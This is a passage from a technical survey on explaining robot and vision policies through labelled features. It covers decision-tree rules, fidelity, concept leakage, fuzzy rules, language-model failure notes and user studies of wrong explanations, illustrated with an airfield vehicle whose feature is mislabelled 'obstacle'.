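Leaving out the unnamed features is another way to test what they contribute. Ahmed and colleagues compared a failure detector that used only named features with one that used the network's full activity. On π0.5 in simulation, the named-feature detector scored 0.991 and the full-activity detector 0.988, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On OpenVLA, the two tied on two sets of tasks, and on the third the named-feature detector scored 0.89 and the full-activity detector 0.91. The unnamed features therefore added almost nothing to failure detection. They could still matter a great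 deal to how the robot chooses its actions, which this comparison didn't measure.

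## Writing explanation rules from labelled features

A ground worker who sees the vehicle brake wants a reason in words, not a list of eight topic values. Explanation software can give that reason by finding which topics occur with which actions and replacing the topic numbers with their labels. Suppose the engineer set up this software when topic 5 was still labelled "obstacle" and forgot to update it after the tests favoured "dark patch".

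### Fitting a rule to the vehicle's actions

The engineer records what the vehicle did at each of the 1,000 held-out images. It braked on 125. A *decision tree* predicts the vehicle's actions with a series of yes-or-no questions, each of which splits the images into two groups. The software looks for the question that leaves the groups least mixed. A common measure of mixing is the *Gini impurity*, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of a group's images on which the vehicle brakes. It is 0 if the vehicle brakes on all or none of the images and 0.5 if it brakes on half.

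| Question | Brakes if yes | Brakes if no | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question | – | 125 of 1,000 | 0.219 |
| Does topic 3 fire? | 50 of 500 | 75 of 500 | 0.218 |
| Does topic 5 fire? | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 0.118 |

Topic 3 hardly helps predict whether the vehicle brakes, so the tree splits on topic 5 first. Each path through a tree is an if-then rule, and the first one here is "if topic 5 is active, the vehicle brakes". The software then replaces "topic 5" with its label, "obstacle", so whenever the vehicle brakes while topic 5 is active, the log entry reads "it braked because of an obstacle".

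The calculation used only firings and brakings. It would have produced the same rule if the engineer had labelled topic 5 "penguin".

### A faithful rule that gives a false reason

*Fidelity* is how often an explanation rule correctly predicts what the policy does. The rule predicts braking on the 100 images where topic 5 fires, and the vehicle brakes on 80 of them, so the rule's fidelity is 80%.

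Of those 80 images, 50 show an obstacle, so "It braked because of an obstacle" is false in at least 30 cases, or 37.5%. The rule is sound, since topic 5 does go with braking, and the error comes from the label. Further work on fidelity would not reveal it, because fidelity compares the rule with the vehicle's actions, not with what was in front of the vehicle.

If the engineer changes the label to "dark patch", the fidelity stays at 80%. But only 7 of the 100 firings lack a dark patch, so at most 7 of the 80 log entries would wrongly mention one.

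Even the 50 entries with a real obstacle could mislead. The vehicle may have braked because the obstacle was dark, but a worker who reads the entry will expect the vehicle to brake for a white van too.

A rule's fidelity should also be compared with a base rate. Suppose the engineer extends the rule to "the vehicle brakes when topic 5 fires and at no other time". This rule is right on 80 + 855 = 935 of the 1,000 images, or 93.5%, but the rule "the vehicle never brakes" is already right on 87.5%. It is more informative to report that the extended rule leaves 45 of the 125 brakings unexplained.

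### Splitting a score into contributions

Several topics may affect the brakes together, and an if-then rule with one topic hides that. An alternative is to fit a linear score to the braking and divide it among the topics. Each topic's contribution is its weight times the difference between its current value and its usual one:

| | Weight | Usual value | Value now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
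| Topic 5, "obstacle" | 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Topic 7, unnamed | 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Topic 3, "runway" | −1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Topic 5 supplies 0.50 of the 0.90 total, or 56%. If the software leaves out topic 7 because it has no name, topic 5's share rises to 0.50 of 0.60, or 83%. The omission makes "obstacle" look like almost the whole reason, although nothing about the vehicle has changed. The explanation should include a line for unnamed topics, even if it can give only their share.

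Ahmed and colleagues used the same calculation to explain alarms from their failure detector:

s − s̄ = Σ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

Here s is the current alarm score, and s̄ is the score of an average frame from a successful attempt. The numbers zⱼ describe the recent activity of the named features, with five numbers for each feature: whether it is on, how much of the time it was on in each of three windows (4, 16 and 64 frames), and how often it switched on or off. The software adds up the terms of all features with the same name, so the result is a list of concepts.

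In one failed attempt by OpenVLA to pick up a black bowl, the decision to close the gripper accounted for 30% of the evidence for the alarm and a forward movement for 13%. The largest share, 32%, came from inactive features that are active in every ordinary frame. The researchers group these features on a separate line, which is better than hiding them, but an operator can learn almost nothing from that line about what went wrong.

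The split is exact because the score is a sum, but it explains the alarm's score, not the robot's action. The researchers chose the weights to distinguish failing attempts from successful ones, so a high contribution may come from something the robot does after it has failed. When they refitted the detector twenty times on resampled data, the top concept usually stayed among the first three. That makes the explanation stable, but a concept that only reflects the result of a failure could be equally stable.

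Contributions can also be exact when their labels are false. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) compares several *concept bottleneck models*, which first score an image for a list of concepts and then choose an answer from those scores alone. Two earlier models often relied on concepts associated with the answer but absent from the image. For an image of a car, the listed reasons included "chauffeur" and "wealthy person".

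Those models also used thousands of concepts for each image. One used an average of 4,238 per image on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so any short list of reasons left out nearly all of them. Schrodi and colleagues instead discovered concepts in an existing network and kept only the 42 strongest for each image. Their model was 79.3% accurate, compared with 80.9% for the original network. With fewer concepts, a short list of reasons leaves out less, but someone still has to name the concepts. Schrodi and colleagues tried labelling them automatically, but had to correct many of the labels by hand.

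### What a silent feature means

So far the log has entries only for moments when topic 5 fires. A rule writer might be tempted to also display "no obstacle ahead" whenever it does not fire.

Topic 5 is inactive on 900 images, and 60 of them show an obstacle. If the vehicle displays "no obstacle ahead" whenever the topic is inactive, the message is false less than 7% of the time. But the whole set has only 120 obstacles, so the vehicle would display the message in front of half of them. Most of the missed obstacles are pale, and a worker beside a white van would see the message almost every time.

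The 7% figure is low mainly because obstacles are rare. A display that always showed "no obstacle ahead" would be wrong on only 12% of the images.

Messages about an active feature rely on the label's precision, and messages about an inactive one rely on its recall. Engineers who choose labels for precision therefore have little basis for saying what an inactive feature means. Ahmed and colleagues chose labels this way, and their naming rule required very little recall, but they limited what their software could report about an inactive feature. If no grasp feature was active, the software had to report that the policy did not represent a grasp, and it could not report that the gripper was empty.

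That is much safer, but still slightly too strong. The policy could represent the grasp through unnamed features, or through activity that the autoencoder missed. On the physical robot, simple classifiers could read every listed concept from the network's full activity on new attempts, so the information was there even for concepts that few features were named after. Several features can share a name, which makes it less likely that they all miss the same grasp, but the accurate sentence would be "none of the features named for a grasp fired".

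Known relations between concepts can expose some mistakes of this kind. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, give the example that the presence of a head should imply the presence of a person. A robot hand, likewise, can't carry a lid without holding it. If the record has "lid carried" on and "lid grasped" off, at least one entry is wrong, and the software can withhold the explanation. This check doesn't show which entry to correct, and it misses the error if both features are off while the hand is carrying the lid.

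### Notes written by a language model

Lists of concepts and percentages are tiring to read, so Ahmed and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write them up as a short diagnosis. It received no images, only the robot's instruction, the steps during which each named concept was on, what a successful attempt would have shown by then, and the concepts that contributed most to the alarm. They instructed it not to mention any other concept. Software checked each diagnosis against the record. The language model wrote 69 to 88% of the final diagnoses, and the rest were fixed sentences built from the same record.

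The researchers first compared the model's answers about grasping, holding, placing and movement with the feature record. On OpenVLA, 85 to 89% matched, and the model correctly described 11 of 12 successful attempts as normal. They then compared the type of failure given in each note with what had happened according to the simulator or, for the physical robot, the labels. They also scored a mechanical rule for determining the type of failure from the feature record.

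| Failed attempts | Number scored | Right type, language model | Right type, mechanical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial tasks | 19 | 2 | 4 |
| OpenVLA, Object tasks | 14 | 9 | 9 |
| OpenVLA, Goal tasks | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Physical robot, stove task | 8 | 3 | 4 |

The three OpenVLA rows add up to the 15 out of 48 mentioned earlier, even though the model's answers usually agreed with the record. The first test measures whether the text is faithful to the features, so a text that repeats every error and gap in them can still get a perfect score.

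According to Ahmed and colleagues, some failures are assigned the wrong type because the record lacks some of the task phases that distinguish the types. For π0.5 in simulation, they found that the type was right for 33% of detected failures and that simple linear methods couldn't read these phases from the part of the network that produces actions.

They support this explanation by pointing out that the mechanical rule did no better than the language model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompt showed the language model the rule's answer and the model kept it for 41 of the 48 failures, so the two results are far from independent. Still, the rule's score of 16 out of 48 shows that the right type can't simply be looked up in the record. The large difference between the Spatial and Object tasks is also consistent with the concepts suiting some failures better than others.

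On the stove task, the false firings of the lid-holding features also made failures harder to diagnose. There were 11 failures, but the robot's hand hid the lid in three of them, which left eight to score. The language model diagnosed three of the eight correctly from a shortened record with only the best feature for each concept, and one from the full record. Eight cases are too few to show that shorter records are better, but adding more named features clearly didn't improve the diagnoses.

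A second task on the same robot, stacking cups, shows why the test should include successful attempts. The model identified the right failure in 4 of 10 cases, but it described at most 2 of the 8 successful attempts as normal. An operator who received those notes would spend much of their time investigating failures that never happened.

### Information that the label hides

"Dark patch" fits topic 5 better than "obstacle", but the policy uses the size of topic 5's value as well as whether it exceeds the threshold. Suppose the value is about 0.2 for dark patches on dry ground and 0.4 on wet ground, and the vehicle brakes harder at 0.4. The log entry "it braked hard because of a dark patch" is then true but incomplete, and a worker will look for something special about the patch when the wet ground caused the harder braking. This is *concept leakage*, in which a labelled feature carries extra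 information that the policy uses and the label doesn't cover.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. They trained one network to score each image for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and a second network to decide from those two scores whether the digit was odd or even. The second network was right 69% of the time, even though none of the images showed a 4 or a 5. The true answer for both concepts was always "no", so someone who knew only those answers would have to guess and would be right half the time.

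It could do this because the scores were graded rather than just "yes" or "no". One image might look slightly more like a 4 than another, and these small differences preserved much of the information about which digit it was. The first network had learned its two concepts separately from the odd-or-even task, so nobody had trained it to pass on the answer.

A second experiment makes the size of the leak easier to see. There were three independent facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and the task was to decide whether at least two were true. The researchers gave the model labels for only two of them. Someone who knows those two facts can answer if they agree. If they differ, the answer depends on the third. Half of the cases where the right answer is "yes" and half of those where it is "no" fall into this undecidable group. If we draw one "yes" case and one "no" case at random,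 both are undecidable a quarter of the time, and then we can only toss a coin to decide which is which. The best possible score is therefore

1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875

The model scored 0.999. It had encoded information about the third fact in the numbers for the first two, and each of those numbers alone predicted the third fact with a score of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. Anyone who read the explanation would have thought the model used only two facts.

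Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, found the same problem in newer models trained on photographs. They measured leakage for each concept as

max(0, I(c, y)/H(y) − I(c*, y)/H(y))

The first fraction is the share of uncertainty about the answer y that the model's concept score c removes. The second is the share that the true concept label c* removes. If the score removes more uncertainty than the true label does, its extra information about y must come from something other than the concept.

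One of the datasets has labels for only 40 object parts but 158 kinds of object to recognise. A classifier given the true part labels got about 12% of the objects right.

| Type of model | Parts identified correctly | Objects identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on only "yes" or "no" for each part | 98% | 9–10% |
| Passes on more detailed numbers | 98–99% | 71–75% |

Both types identified the parts almost perfectly, so testing the labels would not have distinguished them. But most of the second type's success must have come from information that the part names don't describe. Correct labels were also poor evidence that the models were using the named part. On another dataset, at most 10% of the positive weight in the models' heat maps fell on the named part, though the parts were small and the figure depended on how the researchers made the maps.

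In the table, letting only "yes" or "no" through removes the hidden information but also most of the performance. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the restriction as ad hoc, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that hidden information can still get through. Even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined at random, captured useful information about the digits. Schrodi and colleagues also found that random concepts could support accurate answers, but accuracy dropped quickly when they allowed only a few concepts to be active for each image.

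*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests directly for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels no longer describe their images, and then retraining the model. If the retrained model still solves its task well, it must be relying on something other than the meaning of the concepts. An earlier type of model that used continuous concept scores leaked strongly.

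The airfield engineer can't retrain topic 5 on shuffled labels, because it was trained without labels. If anything, that makes leakage more likely, since nothing encouraged the topic to contain only darkness. But the engineer can fit the braking rule twice, once with topic 5 as on or off and once with its exact value. If the second version predicts the braking much better, the value contains information that "dark patch" leaves out. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison for discovering missing concepts. The engineer could probably find the wet ground by sorting the dark patches by the topic's value.

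### Systems whose inputs already have meanings

Guessing what a feature means is a problem only if nobody decided it beforehand. Korpan, Epstein and colleagues (2017), in *WHY*, described a robot navigator whose explanations come from reasons that programmers wrote into it. The navigator contains small procedures called Advisors, each with one purpose, such as getting close to the target. Every Advisor rates each possible movement from 0 to 10, and the robot makes the movement with the highest total. This is the researchers' own example, with four Advisors and four movements:

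| Advisor's purpose | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Support for move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get close to the target | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.49 |
| Get far from obstacles | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Use distant, busy routes | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 | −0.34 |
| Go to unfamiliar places | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 | −0.78 |
| Total | 5 | 19 | 21 | 22 | |

The support measures how much the Advisor favours move 4 over the others. It is the Advisor's rating for that move minus its average rating, divided by the standard deviation of its ratings. The software turns strong support into "want" and strong opposition into "don't want", and omits any support between −0.75 and 0.75. The robot then explains that it moved forward a lot "because I want to get close to our target", although it didn't want to go somewhere it had been before.

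No one had to look at pictures to find out what the first Advisor stands for. The sentence also describes the mechanism correctly, because without that Advisor's ratings, move 3 would have won by 20 to 12.

But the explanation is incomplete. The software left out the Advisor for avoiding obstacles because its support was just below the cut-off, yet without that Advisor, moves 3 and 4 would have tied at 12. Knowing what each Advisor means prevents false labels, but an explanation can still omit a reason that affected the decision. The system can also answer a question about its confidence, and for this decision it reports that its reasons conflict.

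*Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (Yin, Lam and Watson, 2026) fits rules to the commands of a controller that nobody can read. In the simplest case, the controller balances a pole on a cart using the pole's angle and how fast the angle is changing. The rules are *fuzzy*, meaning their conditions can be partly true. The speed might count as 30% "negative" and 70% "neutral", and the rules for both then contribute in those proportions. Under one rule, the force on the cart is about −21,300 if the speed and the angle are both negative. People could argue about where "negative" ends and "neutral" begins, but they know that the number is a speed.

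The rules can still have poor fidelity, and fidelity must be measured carefully when the machine moves. For the pole, the researchers first compared the rules' individual commands with those of the original controller. They then let the rules control the pole and compared its movement with its movement under the original controller.

| Rules | Error in the command | Error in the pole's angle over time |
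|---|---|---|
| Fitted to all states | 103 | 0.0228 |
| Fitted near one starting state | 5 | 0.0247 |
| Same, then refined with data from all states | 8 | 0.0034 |

The second set of rules was about twenty times better at predicting nearby commands, but the pole's movement was no closer to the original. The pole soon left the region the rules fitted. The third set predicted nearby commands slightly less well but reproduced the movement about seven times better. An engineer who checks the airfield rule only on separate images could have the same problem, since an early mistake about braking changes the images the camera records afterwards.

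The language model GPT-5.2 then summarised the pole's rules in a paragraph, claiming that the controller applies forces to oppose the pole's motion. The rules give only the direction and size of the force. Working out whether it opposes the motion requires some physics, which the model must have taken from its training or from background notes. The claim may well be correct, but the rules don't establish it. Yin and colleagues instruct a second language model to answer follow-up questions strictly from the finished report. This limits new unsupported claims, but the second model will repeat any already in the report.

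Fuzzy rules are just as easy to read when their inputs are learned features, so a reader may not notice that the inputs were learned. In *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation*, Qin and Zhao (2026) trained a robot whose network compresses its laser readings into two numbers, which they interpret as "safety" and "efficiency". In one simulated run, "safety" rose to 0.76 as the robot approached obstacles near its target, and charts from a real robot showed similar changes. The names have some basis, because fixed rules link the two numbers to the rewards used in training. But the researchers didn't count how often "safety" was high near obstacles on new runs. Showing which rules were active also doesn't explain why the robot turned, because those rules set the weights of the training reward and a separate network chooses the robot's movement.

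Smith and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Semi-supervised Learning From Demonstration Through Program Synthesis*, used much more modest names. An operator drove an inspection robot around a simulated oil rig. Their software grouped the places the robot had visited into numbered clusters and turned the drive into a short program that visited them in the same order. The command "execute(2)" sends the robot to area 2. Anyone with a map can check whether the robot goes there, and the number doesn't imply anything about why the operator wanted to go there.

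### Wording that matches the tests

The engineer can treat topic 5 in the same way and let each test add only the words it supports:

| Evidence | Sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| The topic's value | "Topic 5 was active." |
| Precision on new images | "There was probably a dark object or a shadow in view." |
| Fidelity on new drives | "The vehicle usually brakes when topic 5 is active." |
| An intervention with controls | "The vehicle braked because topic 5 was active." |

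No single row gives enough evidence to say "It braked because of a shadow". That claim requires the combined test described earlier, in which the engineer changes both the shadow and topic 5. Until the engineer has run that test, it is safer to write "It braked when there was a shadow".

The full sentences, with their counts, belong in the engineer's report. A ground worker needs shorter messages, and the warning about blank displays has to be on a permanent sign because workers need it when the display is blank. If topic 5 is active, the display could show "Braking. Probably a dark object or a shadow." If the vehicle brakes and no named topic is active, it could show "Braking. Reason unknown." The sign beside it would say "This display often misses pale objects. A blank screen does not mean that the vehicle has seen you or that it will stop."

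## How people respond to explanations that are wrong

Suppose the airfield vehicle still shows its old message, "It braked because of an obstacle". A ground worker who sees it brake at a shadow can tell that the message is wrong. But a worker who is beside a white van and expects the vehicle to stop gets no such clue, because the screen stays blank.

Experiments on wrong explanations have measured three outcomes: how much people trust the machine, how accurately they predict its behavior, and how good their own decisions are. How much a worker trusts the vehicle may not match how well they predict it, so a result for one outcome is weak evidence about the others.

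### Wrong reasons from a car that drives well

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people short videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each person saw nine scenes in three versions that differed only in the car's explanation. When the car slowed for a pedestrian, for example, the correct version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." A second version gave the wrong reason (a cyclist), and a third also gave the wrong action ("Merging right"). Participants rated the car from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rely on it or take control.

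| | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car | 37% | 24% | 16% |

A wrong explanation alone lowered people's confidence in the car's driving by about 1.5 points. This drop seems fairly reasonable, though Kaufman and colleagues call it surprising because the driving never changed. A passenger can't tell whether the car mistook a pedestrian for a cyclist or only described the pedestrian wrongly, and mistaking one for the other could matter at the next crossing.

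These errors were easy to see because the pedestrian was in the video and everyone also saw the correct version of the same scene. The results therefore apply to the worker who sees "obstacle" above a bare shadow, but not to the worker beside the white van.

Robot studies often measure trust without testing whether it is deserved. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a firefighting game with 38 players in which a robot teammate declined to help immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained itself, but recovered better over time if it did. The study didn't compare true reasons with false ones, so plausible false ones might have worked just as well. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) found that satisfaction with a robot's explanations was strongly correlated with trust in the robot,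 whatever kind of explanation people received. A satisfaction survey at the airfield would therefore probably give similar results to a trust survey, and neither would show whether workers know what the vehicle will do.

### Predicting an AI from a partly wrong explanation

The best evidence on prediction comes from *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used a task where everyday knowledge was useless. Its 200 participants saw wavy curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each curve's class depended on a small added peak or valley, hidden among natural bumps of similar size. A coloured highlight was meant to mark the part the AI had used. One group saw the highlight on exactly the right stretch, while for the other groups the researchers shifted it so that it overlapped that stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%.

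Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without it. Guessing would give 50%.

| Overlap | Correct predictions | Described the right rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The drop in accuracy between 100% and 85% overlap could be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7). At 70% overlap, people were close to guessing, and nobody in the two lowest groups got more than 75% right. But 40% of people at 70% overlap and 37% at 55% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with perfect highlights. People's ratings of their own understanding were almost unrelated to how well they predicted.

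Perfect explanations didn't guarantee understanding either. With full overlap, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, which would happen less than 1% of the time by guessing. Only 12 of those 23 described the right rule. The other 11 may have learned something else that worked on these curves, or may not have been able to put the rule into words.

Baer and colleagues had no group without highlights, so they can't tell whether the bad highlights misled people or just didn't help. A shifted highlight is also a different kind of error from a false word. A worker who reads "obstacle" has a complete, familiar rule to apply, so their predictions for pale obstacles could easily be worse than guessing.

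### Effects on people's own decisions

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) asked 136 people to identify 12 birds, first alone and then with an AI's answer and explanation. The AI was right about six of the birds. The explanation was a written description for some participants and three supposedly similar photographs for others. An explanation could be wrong even when the answer was right, for example if the photographs showed other species.

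The 53 non-experts identified 49% of the birds when the written explanations were correct and 43% when they were wrong. With photographs, the figures were 49% and 37%. Even with wrong explanations, they did far better than the 6 to 8% they managed alone, but the AI's answers could account for the whole gain. Nobody received the answers without an explanation, so these results can't show whether the wrong explanations helped.

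Wrong explanations may do harm that lasts beyond the task. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which wrong written explanations made people worse at recognising architectural styles, both with the AI and later when they worked alone. At the airfield, a worker who has learned from "obstacle" messages may keep the wrong idea after the engineer corrects the display.

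Wrong explanations can also make wrong answers more convincing. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 1,192 people rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then revise their ratings after seeing an AI's verdict. Some saw only "This is true" or "This is false", and others also saw a reason. A wrong verdict raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points, and a reason raised it by another 0.32. A wrong verdict lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points, and a reason lowered it by another 0.72.

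People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly less likely to be misled. Those who said they knew the topic were, if anything, slightly more likely to believe a false headline when it came with a reason. The researchers selected coherent explanations, so these results are for fairly polished text. In one trivia example, they wrongly treat "The black box in a plane is black" as true and call the correct explanation, that it is bright orange, deceptive. This error doesn't affect the figures above, which are for headlines.

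An explanation may affect people even if it has no content. "It is braking because it needs to slow down" has the form of a reason but gives the worker no information. Psychologists call such explanations *placebic*. Danry and colleagues cite experiments by Langer and colleagues (1978) and Eiband and colleagues (2019) as evidence that even poor explanations can change what people do and believe. The review *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) likewise reports that the mere presence of an explanation can increase trust in an AI's advice, in one case regardless of its quality. It also warns that in studies where explanations seemed to improve decisions, the AI was often much better than the people, who may have been persuaded to copy it.

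*Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) reports an experiment on classifying images in which explanations considerably improved people's performance while they worked with the AI, but also led them to repeat its wrong answers. The explanations had no notable benefit for people's long-term learning.

### When people catch the error

*Over-reliance* means accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong. Explanations don't always increase it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that they reduced it in maze tasks where the AI was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. One kind of explanation highlighted the AI's path through the maze. When the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake. Errors that break a rule this visibly are unusually easy to spot.

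Experts in the bird study also caught some errors, helped by mismatches between the AI's answer and the photographs meant to explain it. When the AI was wrong, experts kept their own correct answer 57% of the time if the photographs didn't match the AI's answer, but only 29% of the time if they did.

*Can You Explain That?* (2019), a study of an image-search game, found that wrong explanations hurt players, sometimes by making them doubt a correct answer. But when most of the machine's answers were wrong, players did much better with explanations than without, apparently because the explanations helped them notice which answers to question.

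People need some independent knowledge to notice that an explanation is wrong. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that people who rightly rejected an AI's advice mostly relied on their own sense of the answer, or noticed that the AI had given a feature a weight they disagreed with. Ground workers know what an obstacle looks like, so they can catch a false "obstacle" message triggered by a shadow, but they have no comparable knowledge of topic 5. Checking whether the reason supports the action won't help much either. Danry and colleagues found that people believed false headlines less when the reason didn't support the verdict, but an obstacle is a good reason to brake, even when the robot is wrong about there being one.

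### What people may hear in "obstacle"

A worker who hears "obstacle" could reasonably assume that the vehicle recognises people as well as equipment, whatever their colour, and can judge whether they block its path, but Topic 5 doesn't support any of these assumptions.

None of these experiments directly tested the effect of the word by giving one group "obstacle" and another group a neutral code for the same feature. Kaufman and colleagues tested words that were plainly false, such as "cyclist" for a pedestrian, not words that were too broad.

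Some researchers remove familiar things from their experiments to avoid this risk. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught people how a robot taxi chooses its route and asked them to predict its path in new settings. The taxi avoided mud and sought out recharge stations, but participants saw these only as yellow squares and green hexagons, so that their existing beliefs about mud wouldn't bias them. This precaution is sensible, but it means the study can't measure how large the bias would have been.

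Narayan also suggests a way to correct wrong assumptions. Participants who looked at incorrect demonstrations and explained their reasoning remembered the robot's behaviour better over time. An engineer could show workers a clip edited to make the vehicle stop for a white van, tell them it is wrong, and ask them to correct it.

An explanation can also directly address the mistake a person is likely to make. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested explanations that contrast the AI's choice with the one a person would probably make. In an experiment with 628 people, these improved later unaided decisions more than explanations that only justified the AI's choice. For the vehicle, a contrastive explanation might be "It reacts to dark patches, not to obstacles as such, so it can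 miss a white van." The experiment didn't involve robots, but this explanation does mention a failure that could hurt someone.

### Hedges, example images and "Reason unknown"

The new display shows "Probably a dark object or a shadow", but the word "probably" may not make workers more careful. Morrison and colleagues tested explanations with hedged wording ("might be", "appears to be"), confident wording ("definitely", "clearly"), or neither. The wording had no significant effect on how people relied on the AI, even though 31 of the 136 participants said that the AI's tone should depend on its confidence.

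Numbers might work better. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared six ways of supporting people's decisions and counts displayed confidence levels among the more helpful ones. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), some people preferred to judge whether a robot would succeed from the results of real trials, while others preferred estimates for the task at hand. The engineer could put a real result on the sign, such as "In tests, it braked for 1 of 10 pale obstacles". That is harder to overlook than "probably", but the 2026 findings describe what people prefer, and nobody has shown that such a sign improves their predictions.

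Example images can make both correct and wrong advice more convincing. In the bird study, non-experts followed correct advice 26 percentage points more often with matching photographs than with mismatched ones. The difference between correct and wrong written explanations was only 3 points and could be chance. But matching photographs also made wrong answers more convincing to experts. Three pictures of dark carts beside the word "obstacle" would match the word and strengthen the wrong belief. Any images the engineer shows should include a shadow that set off topic 5 and a white van that didn't.

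None of these studies tested a notice like "Braking. Reason unknown." The closest evidence is from *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), in which people rated a robot more positively after a planning failure if it showed full awareness of the failure than if it showed none. This suggests that a robot can be honest without losing its users' goodwill. But the result may not apply to such a notice, because a robot that recognises its mistake seems more competent than one that can't explain its braking.

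### A prediction test for ground workers

Habibian and colleagues list measuring what people functionally understand about a learning robot as an open challenge. Yin and colleagues evaluated their fuzzy rules with simulated users, which is quick, but a simulated user may not share a ground worker's idea of an obstacle. Before the vehicle goes into service, the engineer should test real workers on scenes where "obstacle" and its best rival, "dark patch", lead to different predictions:

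1. Film the vehicle approaching 40 new scenes, with foam objects and nobody in its path. Ten contain a dark obstacle, ten a pale obstacle, ten a shadow and ten only bare ground. Cut each clip before the vehicle brakes or drives on.
2. Divide the workers into three groups at random. All of them watch the same practice clips, including what the vehicle did. One group sees the old "obstacle" message, another sees the new message and the warning sign, and the third gets no explanation.
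3. Show everyone the 40 clips without messages, because the word "Braking" would give away the answer. For each clip, ask whether the vehicle will brake, how sure the worker is, and whether it would be safe to stand in front of it.
4. At the end, ask the workers how far they trust the vehicle and what they think makes it brake.

The confidence question comes from *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, where people rated how well they could reason about the robot's answer before guessing it. At the airfield, the question would show whether a worker is unsure about the white van or certain that the vehicle will stop.

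The earlier counts suggest that the vehicle would brake for about seven of the dark obstacles, one of the pale ones, three of the shadows and none of the bare scenes. This table shows how many predictions would be right if workers took each label literally, or if they always predicted that the vehicle would drive on:

| Ten scenes of each kind | Vehicle brakes | "Obstacle" | "Dark patch" | Always "drives on" |
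|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark obstacle | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Pale obstacle | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Shadow | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Bare ground | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total right | | 25 | 29 | 29 |

The name "dark patch" gives better predictions than "obstacle" overall, but no better than always predicting that the vehicle will drive on. It does worse than "obstacle" on shadows, because the vehicle ignores most of them. The overall score is therefore a poor basis for accepting a name.

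The dangerous error is expecting the vehicle to brake for an obstacle when it drives on. Wrongly expecting it to brake at an empty shadow puts nobody at risk. Someone who takes "obstacle" literally makes the dangerous error in 12 of the 20 obstacle scenes, nine of them with pale obstacles. With "dark patch" the error occurs in three scenes, and with "drives on" it occurs in none.

The engineer should therefore compare the groups on the pale obstacles first. If workers who saw the "obstacle" message expect the vehicle to brake for these obstacles more often than workers who got no explanation, the message is worse than none. If the new message and sign make workers expect braking less often, the wording has helped, regardless of how much they say they trust the vehicle.

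A small test can't show that the wording is safe. Even if none of 30 workers shown the new message expects the vehicle to stop for a pale obstacle, almost 10% of all workers who see it could still expect that. The engineer would still have to keep people out of the vehicle's path in a way that doesn't depend on how they read the display.
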